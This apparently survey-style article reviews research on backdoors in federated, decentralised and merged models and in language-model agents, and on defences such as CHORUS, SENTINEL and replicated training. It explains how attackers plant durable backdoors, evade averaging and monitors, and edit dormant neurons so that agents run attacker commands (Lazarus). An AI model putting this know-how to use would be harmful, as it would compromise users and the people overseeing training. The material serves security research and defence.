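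| Threshold (%) | Rounds until the ASR settled below it | Rounds at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 3 |
| 40 | 20 | 16 |
| 30 | 40 | 169 |
| 25 | 250 | 382 |
| 20 | not within 919 rounds | – |

The same backdoor thus lasts 20 rounds or more than 900, depending on the threshold, and 20 is the lowest value this method can give. The two columns also disagree, because the ASR can't have been above 25 percent in 382 rounds if it settled below that level after 250. The settling times presumably come from a smoothed curve, so single rounds can still exceed 25 percent later. The paper's headline figure of 336 rounds is the average count of rounds above the threshold across several versions of the attack. Measured by settling time, the same attacks lasted 120 rounds on average.

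Kaur and colleagues' second measure is volatility. They calculated the standard deviation of the ASR over the latest ten rounds and recorded how long it took to fall within 10, 5 and 3 percentage points. For the attack in the table, this took 44, 353 and 886 rounds. A steady ASR isn't necessarily low, since a backdoor that consistently works on 30 percent of triggered videos would also count as settled. The measure is useful for deciding when to test, because a single reading means little while the ASR is swinging by ten points from round to round.

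A backdoor is also harder to tell from ordinary mistakes at the lower thresholds. Any video model misses some incidents in the dark, and the reported durations don't subtract the misses that an unattacked model would make. An attack success rate (ASR) of 20 percent may be partly or even mostly ordinary error. The results are mixed on whether a backdoor lasts longer after occasional or continuous poisoning. With federated averaging, the ASR took 120 rounds to settle below 25 percent after occasional poisoning and 82 after continuous poisoning. With FedProx, a variant that keeps local models closer to the shared one, it took 119 rounds after occasional poisoning and 136 after continuous poisoning.

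Many studies don't measure how long a backdoor lasts. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 19 studies of backdoors planted by several cooperating participants, and 12 of them reported no period in which only honest updates arrived. The review uses "exposure" for an attack's success while poisoning continues and "persistence" for the success that remains after the last poisoned update. Some of the studies that measured persistence found durable backdoors. After 120 rounds of only honest updates, one attack still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.5 percent on handwritten digits, 79.5 percent on CIFAR-10 and 57.8 percent on road signs. Another reached 86.7 percent after 100 rounds, but that was the best of three runs.

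Lian and colleagues also examined the claim that a backdoor becomes stronger and lasts longer when several attackers each plant one piece of the trigger. Earlier studies had compared several attackers who each had a piece with one attacker who had the whole trigger, so both the number of attackers and the splitting of the trigger differed. In 875 new training runs, adding attackers raised the ASR by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the set-up. Splitting the trigger among the same number of attackers changed the ASR by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions were tuned equally. A reported gain in durability may therefore be largely because the attacker sent more poisoned updates.

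### Weights that honest training seldom changes

In 2022, most known backdoors in federated learning faded soon after the attacker stopped participating. Zhang and colleagues traced this to weights that both the backdoor and the ordinary task use. If a backdoor depends on such a weight, an honest participant's update will eventually push the weight back, and the chance that this hasn't happened yet shrinks with each round.

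Most of the norm of an honest participant's typical update comes from a small number of weights. For example, if an update changes one weight by 3 and 99 others by 0.1 each, its squared norm is 9 + 0.99 = 9.99, and the single large change accounts for 90 percent of it. Zhang and colleagues' Neurotoxin attack confines the poisoned update to weights that honest participants barely change.

The Neurotoxin paper compared its method with earlier attacks on ten language and image tasks, with norm clipping on the server throughout. In one test on Reddit, the ordinary backdoor's success rate fell below 50 percent after 11 rounds and to zero after 24. The Neurotoxin backdoor stayed above 50 percent for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170, about six or seven times as long, depending on the threshold. This was one of the best results, and the paper's more general claim is that the method doubles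 durability. Neurotoxin could also plant backdoors triggered by a single word, which updates from honest participants had almost always overwritten in earlier attacks.

The Trojan neuron from the road-sign example is an extreme case, since plain gradient descent on ordinary images never changes its weights. It could still fade if the training uses weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If all of the neuron's weights and its bias shrink to a fraction s of their original size, its activation falls to 0.5 × s and its outgoing weight to 10 × s, so the trigger adds 5 × s² points. The attack on the stop sign needs more than 3 points, so it fails once s falls below about 0.77.

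Another approach considers all the weights together. In *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on clean data normally moves a model out of the region of weights where the backdoor works. They also found that this takes longer if the region is flat, meaning that small changes to the weights hardly affect the backdoor.

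### Fine-tuning on fresh data

Models trained by a single company also change after release, because the world changes. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023) simulated this in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They poisoned the training data once, then repeatedly fine-tuned the model on new, clean data that drifted a little further each time. The digits rotated by another 4 degrees with each update, and the photographs shifted in colour. This artificial drift was large enough that, without updates, accuracy on the digits would have fallen from 99 to 46 percent after 15 shifts.

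Their measure, survivability, is the number of updates for which the ASR stays above 50 percent, a threshold they chose, after the poisoning stops. It resembles lifespan, but each update is a complete fine-tuning run, so the numbers aren't comparable with rounds of federated learning. Three kinds of backdoor, from a visible patch to a faint warping of the image, faded over successive updates. Accuracy on clean images stayed level, so a developer who watched only that would not have noticed the backdoors fading.

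Several conditions affected how fast this happened:

- Larger drift in the data sped up forgetting.
- More visible triggers lasted longer. The warping attack, the hardest to see, was also the first to go.
- Backdoors planted during the initial training usually lasted longer than those planted during the first update.
- A higher learning rate, which makes each training step larger, removed backdoors faster.

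The third result seems to contradict the timing experiment, in which early backdoors disappeared first, because "early" means something different in each. Bagdasaryan and colleagues inserted one update into a model that still had most of its learning left to do, while Li and colleagues left poisoned examples in the data until the initial training was complete.

A developer can control the learning rate. At the highest constant rate tested, no backdoor survived a single update, but accuracy after 15 updates fell from 99 to 91 percent on digits and from 92 to 60 percent on photographs. A schedule that raised the rate steeply and then lowered it removed the backdoor after one update in most cases, and accuracy was 99 percent on digits and 91 percent on photographs.

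Li and colleagues also derived how many steps of clean fine-tuning bring a poisoned model back to within a distance ε of the clean one:

steps = α γₚ / ( ε × (α σₚ + (1 − α) σ_b) )

Here α is the share of training data that the attacker poisoned. σₚ and γₚ are the lower and upper limits on how sharply the training error for the backdoor task curves as the weights change, and σ_b is the lower limit for the ordinary task. If σₚ and σ_b are equal, the bracket reduces to a constant and the number of steps is proportional to α, so a model with 20 percent poisoned data takes twice as many steps to recover as one with 10 percent.

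The experiments didn't confirm this. Survivability rose with the share of poisoned data at first, but beyond a certain share it fell, eventually to zero. The derivation assumes that the training error forms a bowl with one lowest point, which every downhill path reaches. A real network's error has many low points, so the proof that enough clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor doesn't apply to real networks. The evidence that clean fine-tuning works in practice comes from two datasets of small images and three attacks.

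A fading backdoor can also be harder to detect. Neural Cleanse, a backdoor scanner, looks for a small change that makes a model assign almost any input to one label. The change must work nearly every time, and a partly faded backdoor doesn't work that reliably. When Li and colleagues lowered the required success rate to 50 percent, the average anomaly score of clean models rose to 2.27, above the detection threshold of 2.

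### A signal that disappears once the model has learned

A server that monitors updates has a different problem with timing. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, studied participants who together teach a language model to answer questions by training a shared adapter. All the participants are honest, but some have unknowingly collected poisoned examples from public sources. The team tracked how much of each combined update served the backdoor:

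signal-to-noise ratio = ‖part of the update along the backdoor direction‖² / ‖rest of the update‖²

The estimated backdoor direction is the average update from participants with poisoned data minus the average update from participants with clean data. If the combined update moves 3 units in that direction and 4 units at right angles to it, the ratio of the squared distances is 9/16, or about 0.56.

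Over 100 rounds, the ratio rose quickly, peaked, and then declined slowly. The decline doesn't mean the model was forgetting the backdoor, because once the model gives the attacker's answer to triggered questions, the poisoned examples produce almost no error, so they barely change the weights. In the example, if the backdoor part of the update shrinks from 3 units to 0.3, the ratio drops to 0.006, and participants with poisoned data send nearly the same updates as everyone else. A server that starts monitoring at this stage may find nothing unusual, even though the backdoor is fully in place.

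With 10 percent of all training data poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) ended between 93 and 99.5 percent on two models of about 7 billion parameters each. The poisoned data were present throughout, which Lian and colleagues call exposure, so the study doesn't establish how long the backdoor would last once the data were clean. The signal peaked sooner when more participants had poisoned data. The peak was highest when half of them did, partly because the estimate of the direction becomes unreliable with few clean participants to compare against.

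The server couldn't use this measurement for detection, because taking it requires knowing whose data are poisoned. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, Krum and another filter kept the ASR near zero as long as fewer than half the participants had poisoned data, and failed only above that. These results are more encouraging than their conclusion that existing defences are fundamentally ineffective.

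### A race between planting and forgetting

If honest training erases backdoors, a model's owner might be able to use it as a defence. In *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) set out to calculate how far the owner can rely on it. In their scheme, the owner assigns one training step at a time to a randomly chosen outside trainer. Each step is malicious with probability p and honest with probability q = 1 − p, and planting the backdoor takes τ (tau) malicious steps. They model the process as a Markov chain whose state is the number of malicious steps completed so far, so the chances for the next step depend only on that number.

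Suppose an attacker needs τ = 3 malicious steps, and each training step has probability p = 0.1 of being malicious. In the attacker's best case, honest steps don't undo partial progress. Each malicious step then takes 1/p = 10 steps to arrive on average, so the attacker needs an average of τ/p = 30 steps.

In the worst case, any honest step wipes out the progress, so the three malicious steps must come in a row. The average wait for the first is again 10 steps. To get two in a row, the attacker must first get one and then take another step, which is malicious only one time in ten; otherwise the count starts again from zero. Such an attempt takes 10 + 1 = 11 steps on average, and it takes ten attempts, which makes 110 steps. By the same reasoning, three in a row take (110 + 1) × 10 = 1,110 steps. The general formula gives the same answer:

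(1 − p^τ) / (q × p^τ) = 0.999 / (0.9 × 0.001) = 1,110

The expected wait differs by a factor of 37, depending only on what an honest step does to a half-planted backdoor.

Once the backdoor works, it survives up to π honest steps in a row (π is a count here, not 3.14), and one more pushes the ASR below the threshold. A single malicious step restores it to full strength. The expected time until the model forgets the backdoor is therefore the wait for π + 1 honest steps in a row:

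A = (1 − q^(π+1)) / (p × q^(π+1))

After that, the model is assumed to be one malicious step short of a working backdoor. The wait for its return, R, is 1/p steps if honest steps preserve progress and 1/p^τ if they reset it. In the long run, the backdoor works for a fraction A/(A + R) of the time.

Seddik and colleagues calibrated the model on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and found τ = 2 and π = 27. In other words, planting the backdoor took two steps and forgetting it took 28. Putting these values into the formulas gives the share of time for which the backdoor works:

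| Malicious steps (%) | If honest steps preserve progress (%) | If honest steps reset progress (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 94.8 | 64.4 |

Natural forgetting is thus a weak defence once a tenth of the steps are malicious, even under the assumption that favours the owner. In a test where 50 of the 100 trainers were malicious, the attack success rate was 99.5 percent after 10,000 steps.

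The owner in this scheme can also check a random 10 percent of steps, and each check has a 90 percent chance of catching a malicious step. Rejecting those steps lowers p only from 0.1 to 0.091. Penalizing trainers who are caught matters more, because each catch cuts that trainer's chance of being picked again by about a fifth. With checks and penalties, the ASR in the same test ended at 7.2 percent, clean accuracy was unaffected, and training took about 3 percent longer.

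The chain has one trainer per step, but federated learning averages many updates in each round, so a round can be partly malicious and partly honest. The chain also treats τ and π as constants, but the timing experiment suggests that π grows as a model converges, and Li and colleagues found that π depends on the learning rate and the data.

The assumption that one honest step either preserves all the attacker's progress or destroys it is a simplification meant to give upper and lower limits. *Your Neighbors Know (2026)* gives some idea of what happens between those limits in decentralised learning, where participants exchange models with their neighbours and there is no server. After a single attacker stopped, the average ASR of the honest participants dropped by only 30 percentage points in 80 rounds, and it rebounded quickly when the attacker resumed. This slow, incomplete forgetting is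 closer to the attacker's best case.

Seddik and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know when training will end. An attacker who knew could poison the last few steps, leaving no time for the model to forget the backdoor, and the date is easy to guess if a company releases models on a regular schedule. Finally, the owner must be able to check a step, which requires access to the data behind it. The owner has that access in this scheme, unlike a server in federated learning.

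## Language models trained or merged by many parties

In federated learning, a server combines everyone's updates, and in Seddik and colleagues' scheme, an owner chooses who trains next. Some language models are built without such a coordinator. Independent participants pool their computers or finished models, and each decides what to accept from the others.

### Splitting the data or splitting the model

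In data parallelism, each participant trains a complete copy of the model on its own share of the data. Federated averaging is one form of this. When there is no server, each participant averages its copy with those of a few neighbours, so whatever one copy has learned spreads through the network over several rounds.

In pipeline parallelism, each participant holds a stage, a run of consecutive layers. The first stage converts the text into lists of numbers, runs them through its layers, and sends the resulting activations to the second stage. The last stage predicts the next word and compares it with the correct one. Error signals called gradients then travel back through the stages, and each participant uses them to adjust its own weights. The middle stages handle only numbers, not text.

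A pipeline splits a model into stages held by different participants, so they can train a model that is too large for any one of their machines. In some systems, several participants hold copies of each stage.

An attacker in a data-parallel network can change any weight, but averaging dilutes the change. In a pipeline with one participant per stage, an attacker can change only its own layers, but those layers go into the finished model without being averaged.

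### A backdoor in one middle stage

An attack published in 2024 targeted pipelines by flipping the signs of activations and sending noise in place of gradients. This damages the whole model, so anyone watching the training error will notice. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first backdoor planted from inside a pipeline.

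In one experiment, four participants fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2 1B Instruct, a small language model, on conversations about finance. Each participant held four of the model's layers, and the attacker held the second group of four. The attacker wanted the model to answer dangerous requests whenever a particular word appeared in the prompt.

An attacker in this position can't poison the data or read the model's answers. However, the activations that reach the second stage carry information about the words in the prompt, because the later layers need it to form an answer. The trigger word therefore changes the input to the attacker's layers, and weights in those layers can respond to it, much as the Trojan neuron responds to the striped corner.

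The finished model answered 94 percent of the dangerous requests that contained the trigger, according to an automated safety classifier. The backdoor accounts for only part of this, since the same fine-tuning without an attacker produced a model that answered about 20 percent. The error on held-out finance conversations was almost the same with and without the attack, so the other participants would not have noticed it from the usual measurements.

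Ersoy and colleagues then gave the model extra safety training, using good answers to dangerous requests. The trigger still worked on more than 60 percent of the test requests. A simpler version of the attack, which inserted the whole backdoor when fine-tuning began, did not survive the safety training. One possible reason is that a backdoor planted at the start has to last through all the later training.

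The attacker needs to know the base model and which of its layers they will hold. Participants have to share the base model anyway, and an attacker who is unsure of their position can prepare for every stage of the pipeline, so neither requirement is much of an obstacle. The evidence comes from only one small model, one training set and one position in the pipeline. The attack, the safety training and the test also drew on a single collection of dangerous requests, so results could differ for other kinds of request. The paper leaves defences to future work.

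### An adapter that infects its neighbours

Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, study data parallelism without a server. This setup suits organisations such as hospitals or banks that want to train a model together but can't pool their documents. All participants use the same fixed base model, and each trains only an adapter of about 80 megabytes.

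In the main experiments, 16 participants had three neighbours each and trained for 24 rounds. In each round, a participant trained its adapter, sent it to its neighbours, and averaged it with the three it received. A single attacker added poisoned examples to its data, which taught its adapter to refuse any request containing a trigger word. The attacker also ignored the adapters its neighbours sent.

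Each adapter counts for a quarter of the average, compared with one hundredth in the earlier federated example, so the attacker doesn't need to scale up its change. After one round, each neighbour has a quarter of the attacker's change. In the next round, it passes a quarter of that, or a sixteenth of the original, to its own neighbours, and receives another quarter of the attacker's change. If honest training didn't counteract this, every participant would drift towards the attacker's full change, because the attacker's adapter is the only one that never moves towards the others.

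The backdoor can spread for some time before tests detect it. The Trojan neuron from the road-sign example works only if its weights are above about 77 percent of full strength, so a tester would measure no effect at 50 percent and the full effect at 80 percent. The results in the language models looked similar. In one set of runs, the attacker's neighbours never trained on a poisoned example. Their attack success rate (ASR) stayed at the normal refusal rate for about ten rounds and then climbed above 50 percent.

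Biswas and colleagues tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on two sets of instructions. The neighbours' final attack success rate averaged between 48 and 63 percent, depending on the combination of model and instructions, although individual runs varied widely.

### How neighbours test an adapter

Many defences for federated learning look for outliers among all the updates, but a participant here receives only three adapters. *Your Neighbors Know*, an earlier paper by the same group, reconstructs a trigger by adjusting an image's pixels, which has no equivalent in text. In the group's new method, CHORUS, each participant runs two tests on every adapter it receives before averaging them.

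The first test relies on language models' tendency to imitate examples in their prompt. The receiver writes a prompt with three sample exchanges, one of which pairs a request containing an unusual word with a refusal. It then makes a harmless request containing the same word. A model with a refusal backdoor is much more likely to copy the refusal than a clean model, even though the word isn't the attacker's trigger. In one comparison that used the common word "the" instead, the attacker's adapter refused 60 percent of the time, compared with 6.7 percent for a clean adapter. Each receiver measures the refusal rate over 30 prompts and shares it with the adapter's other receivers. They reject the adapter if most of them measured a rate above 25 percent.

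The second test looks for a refusal sentence that the adapter has memorised. The receivers give the adapter prompts that contain no refusals, collect phrases that keep recurring in its answers, and pool them. Each receiver then measures how much more probable a phrase becomes when the prompt includes it as an example:

movability = average of [ log-probability per token with the example − log-probability per token without it ]

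ratio = movability of the received adapter / movability of the receiver's own adapter

Putting a sentence in the prompt makes it much more probable if the adapter has never learned it, but changes little if the adapter has memorised it, because the sentence was already probable. Movability measures this change. For one of the attacker's refusals, the receivers' own adapters had a movability of 1.07, which means each token (a word or part of a word) became about 2.9 times as probable. The attacker's adapter had a movability of −0.08, so the ratio of its movability to theirs was close to zero. A receiver rejects an adapter if this ratio is below 0.1 for any phrase.

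The first test caught 90 percent of the attacker's adapters and the second 92 percent, but together they caught all of them, because they tend to miss adapters in different rounds. The attacker's average score on the first test peaked at 93 percent in round 3 and fell to 47 percent by round 24, probably because an example has less effect on an adapter that has already learned the behaviour well. The second test is weakest in the first rounds, when the receivers haven't yet collected enough answers.

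The table gives the range across the four combinations of model and data. AlignIns is a detector for federated learning that compares update directions, and Biswas and colleagues adapted it to work with only a few neighbours. The last row is an ideal defence that is given the attacker's identity.

| Defence | ASR of the attacker's neighbours (%) | Attacker's adapters rejected (%) | Honest adapters rejected (%) |
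|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2–62.6 | – | – |
| AlignIns | 0.2–23.0 | 75.0–96.8 | 34.3–37.3 |
| CHORUS | 0.0–2.2 | 100 | 0.1–4.7 |
| Ideal | 0.0–1.7 | 100 | 0 |

The remaining 2.2 percent is about the rate at which a clean model refuses such requests. CHORUS also worked when three of the 16 participants were attackers, and when an attacker averaged in its neighbours' adapters as the other participants did. A detector that classifies adapters by the geometry of their weights missed the averaging attacker in all 22 attempts.

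Sharing the test results adds only about 400 bytes per adapter, but running the tests makes training take 3.0 to 4.1 times as long. CHORUS also requires most of each participant's neighbours to be honest, so a participant with three neighbours can tolerate one attacker. In a network that anyone can join, one person could run several participants and outvote the honest ones.

Both tests look for refusals, and Biswas and colleagues tested only refusal backdoors, so the results don't apply to a backdoor like the one in the pipeline, which makes a model answer requests it should refuse. The second test's threshold also leaves little margin for honest adapters. Their lowest ratio was 0.110, just above the cut-off, while the attackers' ratios never exceeded 0.024. Finally, an attacker that trained against the first test later passed it, and only the second test kept it out. The experiments include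 no attacker that trained against the second test.

### Merging finished models

People also merge models after training, because an average of several fine-tuned versions of the same base model often works better than any one of them. A backdoored model on a public hub may end up in such a merge.

Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, treat a backdoor as a difference between two sets of weights:

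backdoor vector = weights of the backdoored model − weights of a clean model fine-tuned for the same task

Adding this vector to the clean model gives the backdoored one. For the road-sign neuron, the vector contains the neuron's weights and bias, and zeros everywhere else.

A common way to merge models is to add up how far each has moved from the base model, and multiply the total by a merging coefficient, λ (lambda):

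merged model = base + λ × sum of (fine-tuned model − base)

With ten models and λ = 0.1, this is a plain average. If one of the ten has a backdoor, its weights are those of a clean model plus the backdoor vector, so the result is:

merged model = average of ten clean models + 0.1 × backdoor vector

At a tenth of its strength, the road-sign neuron adds 5 × 0.1² = 0.05 points to the wrong score, far below the 3 it has to exceed.

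Other triggers depend less on the planted weights. Since the base model is public, an attacker can look for a patch that already pushes its answers towards the target label. Models fine-tuned from that base tend to share the weakness, so averaging them doesn't remove it. Suppose that such a fitted patch adds 2.5 points in every model, and that the backdoor vector changes a single weight, which adds another 10 points at full strength. A plain patch has only the planted weight to rely on:

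| Merging coefficient | Points from a plain patch | Points from a fitted patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 2.7 |

With a coefficient of 0.1, the plain patch no longer turns the stop sign into a speed-limit sign, but the fitted patch still does.

Pawlak and colleagues found the same pattern when they merged one backdoored model with nine clean ones. They used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text descriptions, and two sets of photographs with 100 classes each. They also tested a defence that subtracts the vector of a simple, known backdoor from the merged model, in the hope that the unknown backdoor resembles it. The ranges in the table cover two choices of known backdoor:

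| Backdoor in one of ten models | ASR on CIFAR-100 (%) | ASR on ImageNet-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain patch | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Fitted patch | 27.3 | 84.0 |
| Fitted patch, with the defence | 16.6–20.7 | 65.3–66.8 |
| Fitted patch, vector strengthened for merging | 97.2 | 99.99 |
| Strengthened vector, with the defence | 89.2–94.7 | 99.8–99.9 |

Accuracy on clean pictures was almost the same in every case. The defence takes little compute and weakens ordinary fitted backdoors, but a backdoor that still works on two thirds of triggered pictures works too often to count as controlled. The defence does very little against the strengthened version, so the paper's claim that it remains effective against unknown threats is too strong.

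Fitted patches also make the attack success rate (ASR) harder to interpret, because they have some effect even on a merge of ten clean models. To find out how much of the ASR is due to the backdoor vector, a tester would have to try the same patch on a clean merge and subtract the ASR measured there. Pawlak and colleagues tested only image models and note that the method's use on large language models remains to be explored.

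### Repeating segments of training

CHORUS tests what a participant sends. Another approach is to check whether a participant did the training it claims. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) consider a client who doesn't trust the cloud company it pays to train a model. The client divides the training into segments, picks some at random, and has several other companies repeat each one from the same checkpoint.

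Training involves some randomness, so honest companies return models with different weights, but these models behave much alike. A company that also planted a backdoor returns a model that behaves differently. The client measures the distance between every pair of models by comparing their responses to partly masked inputs, finds the tightest cluster of distances, and uses a statistical test to check whether the main company's model belongs with it. Comparing the weights directly is less reliable, because an attacker can plant a backdoor while changing them very little.

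In 15 runs, each with eight honest and eight malicious servers, the method classified 239 of the 240 servers correctly. It caught all 120 malicious servers and misclassified one honest server as malicious. The paper's abstract gives the detection rate for malicious servers as 99.6 percent, slightly lower than the detailed results show.

The extra cost depends on the number of repeated segments, m, the number of steps in each, k, and the number of servers, n. If the whole training run has T steps, then:

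extra steps = m × k × (n − 1)

chance of checking a single poisoned segment = m × k / T

One of the image classifiers took 45 segments of 2,000 steps, or 90,000 steps in total. The costs as a percentage of the original training would be:

| Segments repeated | Chance of checking one poisoned segment (%) | Extra cost with 8 servers (%) | Extra cost with 16 servers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 78 | 167 |
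| 15 | 33 | 233 | 500 |
| 45 | 100 | 700 | 1,500 |

Random checks are more likely to include a poisoned segment if the attacker has to poison more than one. With ten poisoned segments, five random checks have about a 73 percent chance of including at least one. The client can't save much by using fewer servers, because the statistical test needs about six honest ones to be reliable. Jia and colleagues also assume that malicious servers don't plant the same backdoor, because models that shared a backdoor would form their own cluster.

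Most of these tests used image classifiers. In a small test, the method also classified all five servers correctly when they trained BERT, a language model, to sort news articles by topic. The method doesn't yet work for models that write text, because its distance measure applies only to classifiers.

### Checking one step at a time

Proof-of-Training-Steps, which Seddik, Souihi and colleagues presented in *Pots* (2025), does apply to models that write text. After each training step, the trainer gives an auditor the new weights, the batch of examples and all the settings. The auditor starts from the previous checkpoint and repeats the step, but updates only the last layer or the last few. The step passes if the two versions of those layers are close enough:

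‖ auditor's last layers − trainer's last layers ‖ < threshold

This shortcut works because every change in a single step depends only on the starting weights and the batch. The auditor can update only the last layer and still get the same result for that layer as an honest trainer, apart from tiny rounding differences. Over several steps the results no longer match, because the trainer has also updated the earlier layers and the auditor hasn't. In the experiments, detection got worse when the auditor checked up to four steps at once.

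Seddik and colleagues tested four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. For most of them, checking only the last layer revealed a batch in which 10 percent of the examples were poisoned. With Llama-3.2 1B, the poisoning became visible only at 50 percent, unless the auditor also checked some of the preceding layers. The method also detected when a trainer secretly ran extra poisoned steps. A check was up to three times as fast as a training step, so checking every step adds at least a third to the computing time. Checking a random sample of steps adds less.

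Some of these tests used real backdoors. In one attack, a single training step with 10 percent of the batch poisoned made the models refuse 16 to 56 percent of requests with the trigger and 6 to 11 percent without it. The other attack was supposed to make the models answer dangerous requests when the trigger was present, but the rates at which they answered with and without it never differed by more than 8 percentage points. The poisoned step in that attack mostly made the models less safe whether or not the trigger was present, and planted at most a weak backdoor.

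The protocol detects false reports about training, but a trainer who openly hands over a poisoned batch will pass. The auditor must therefore be able to inspect the data, so the protocol is unsuitable for the organisations in the CHORUS example. The auditor also needs the same hardware as the trainer, and the protocol is poorly suited to LoRA adapters because they leave the last layer unchanged.

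### Monitoring the traffic between stages

Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, designed a check for pipelines in which several workers hold copies of each stage. Trusted verifier machines sit between the stages, and all activations and gradients pass through them. For each stage, a verifier keeps a running average of what the workers send:

new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × mean of the latest values

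With β = 0.9, a latest mean of 2.1 moves an average of 2.0 only to 2.01, so the average follows the training slowly and one odd value barely shifts it. The verifier measures how far each worker's numbers are from the average and flags those outside the normal range. It bans a worker after one extreme deviation or five milder ones. A worker can clear earlier violations by sending normal values for long enough.

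Checking workers with SENTINEL takes much less computation than repeating their work, and the verifiers can run on ordinary processors. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained models with up to 4 billion parameters and used up to 176 workers. SENTINEL's F1 score, which combines the share of attackers caught with the share of accusations that are correct, was above 90 percent. The system needs trusted verifiers, honest workers in the first and last stages, an initial period without any attackers, and an honest majority in every other stage.

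The attacks in these tests were all meant to disrupt training, for example by sending constant values, random noise, flipped signs or old results. Weaker attacks sometimes went undetected, and Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that these have a negligible effect on whether the model converges. But a negligible effect on convergence doesn't rule out a backdoor, which is supposed to leave ordinary training undisturbed. In Ersoy and colleagues' pipeline, the model learned its finance task almost as well with the attacker as without. If the training text doesn't contain the trigger, the attacker's stage may send activations that look quite normal, and the running average would gradually adapt to any small change.

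A second participant could instead repeat the suspect stage's training step, using the same activations and gradients, and compare the resulting weights. This should reveal weight changes that didn't come from training, as long as the two machines compute nearly the same results. But Dolatabadi and colleagues point out that duplicating all the work would use half of the available computing power.

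## Backdoors made by editing a few neurons

Someone who can write to a finished checkpoint can set individual weights directly, so they don't have to poison data, take part in training or make a backdoor that survives other people's updates. Early edits were crude. Gu and colleagues only strengthened a backdoor that training had already planted, and Dumford and Scheirer changed weights at random and kept the changes that worked.

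### Neurons as logical conditions

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the guesswork with design. Their starting point is that one neuron can compute a logical condition. Let a be 1 if a certain mark is in the picture and 0 if it isn't, and let b do the same for another mark:

| Condition | Neuron |
|---|---|
| a and b | max(0, a + b − 1) |
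| a or b | max(0, a + b) |
| not a | max(0, 1 − a) |

Each neuron's output is above zero exactly when its condition holds. An attacker can in principle feed such neurons into one another to build any rule, such as "a sticker on the sign and no snow on the road".

Most neurons in a trained network, however, respond to a mixture of patterns, and their activations on triggered and ordinary inputs overlap. Hong and colleagues therefore look for neurons that the network can do without and that already react a little differently to the trigger. They enlarge that difference from layer to layer, then connect it to the target label. About 90 percent of the filters in an image network (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern everywhere in a picture) could each be altered with a loss of less than 5 percent in accuracy, which leaves plenty of room for such edits.

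They tested the method on handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and faces of public figures, with four network designs. Every backdoored model had an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 96 percent and lost less than 3 percent in accuracy. The attacker needed a few pictures similar to the training data, but not the training data itself.

Small changes are easy to remove and large ones are easy to spot, as with δ in federated learning. Hong and colleagues adjusted their edits to avoid both problems. They argue by analogy that no defence will ever be complete, just as no tool can find every piece of malicious code in a compiled program. They don't prove this, but cryptographers have proved something similar for certain specially constructed backdoors.

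### Lazarus

In November 2026, Microsoft researchers published Lazarus, an attack on language models that work as agents. An agent is a language model connected to software that runs the commands the model writes, for instance to edit files or test a program. The attacker edits the model's checkpoint but not the software. When the trigger appears, the model writes the attacker's command, and the software runs it like any other. The trigger can be in the user's request or in something the agent reads, such as an error message.

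According to *Lazare, veni foras*, the paper on the attack, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running the Opus 4.5 model, found the core idea in February 2026. The researchers then spent months formalising it, testing it and building detectors. They also cite a precedent from 2023, when Mithril Security edited a language model to state one chosen falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The edited model still scored normally on standard benchmarks.

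A language model writes one token at a time. For each new token, a list of numbers, h, passes through the model's layers, and each layer adds to those numbers. At the end, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by comparing h with that token's output vector. Lazarus changes neurons in the last layer that adds to h, where an edit affects the scores most directly.

These neurons are gated, which makes them slightly more complicated than the Trojan neuron in the road-sign example. Each has three lists of weights, called gate (g), up (u) and down (d):

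gate score z = g · h

activation = silu(z) × (u · h)

contribution = activation × d

silu(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

The dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The function silu leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost nothing, so the gate decides whether the neuron does anything. If u · h is 2, for example:

| Gate score | silu of the gate score | Activation |
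|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.97 | 9.93 |

Suppose that the down weights raise the score of one particular token by a point for each unit of activation, and that this token is 6 points behind the model's favourite. With a gate score of 5 it gains 9.93 points and wins. With a gate score of −5 it loses 0.07 points, and the model carries on as before. (Real models also rescale the list before they compute the scores, which this example leaves out.)

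A single gate can only detect a trigger if a weighted sum of the numbers in h separates triggered inputs from ordinary ones. The researchers tested this with linear classifiers, which distinguished the two kinds of input more than 96 percent of the time in all three models. The models' internal representations already made the trigger easy to detect after ordinary training, so the attacker doesn't need to train them to detect it. For triggers that the agent encounters while working, classifiers did better than chance even on text from before the trigger appeared, because the surrounding task predicted it.

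### Why a dormant neuron can be reused

The attacker looks for dormant neurons, which *Lazare, veni foras* identifies by experiment. Hold the gates of a set of neurons at zero, run the model on ordinary text, and compare its predictions with those of the intact model. The set is dormant if the average difference is small enough:

average of KL( intact prediction ‖ prediction without the neurons ) ≤ κ

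The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero if they are identical. If the average KL is at most κ, the average share of probability that moves between tokens is at most √(κ/2), or about 2.2 percent for κ = 0.001.

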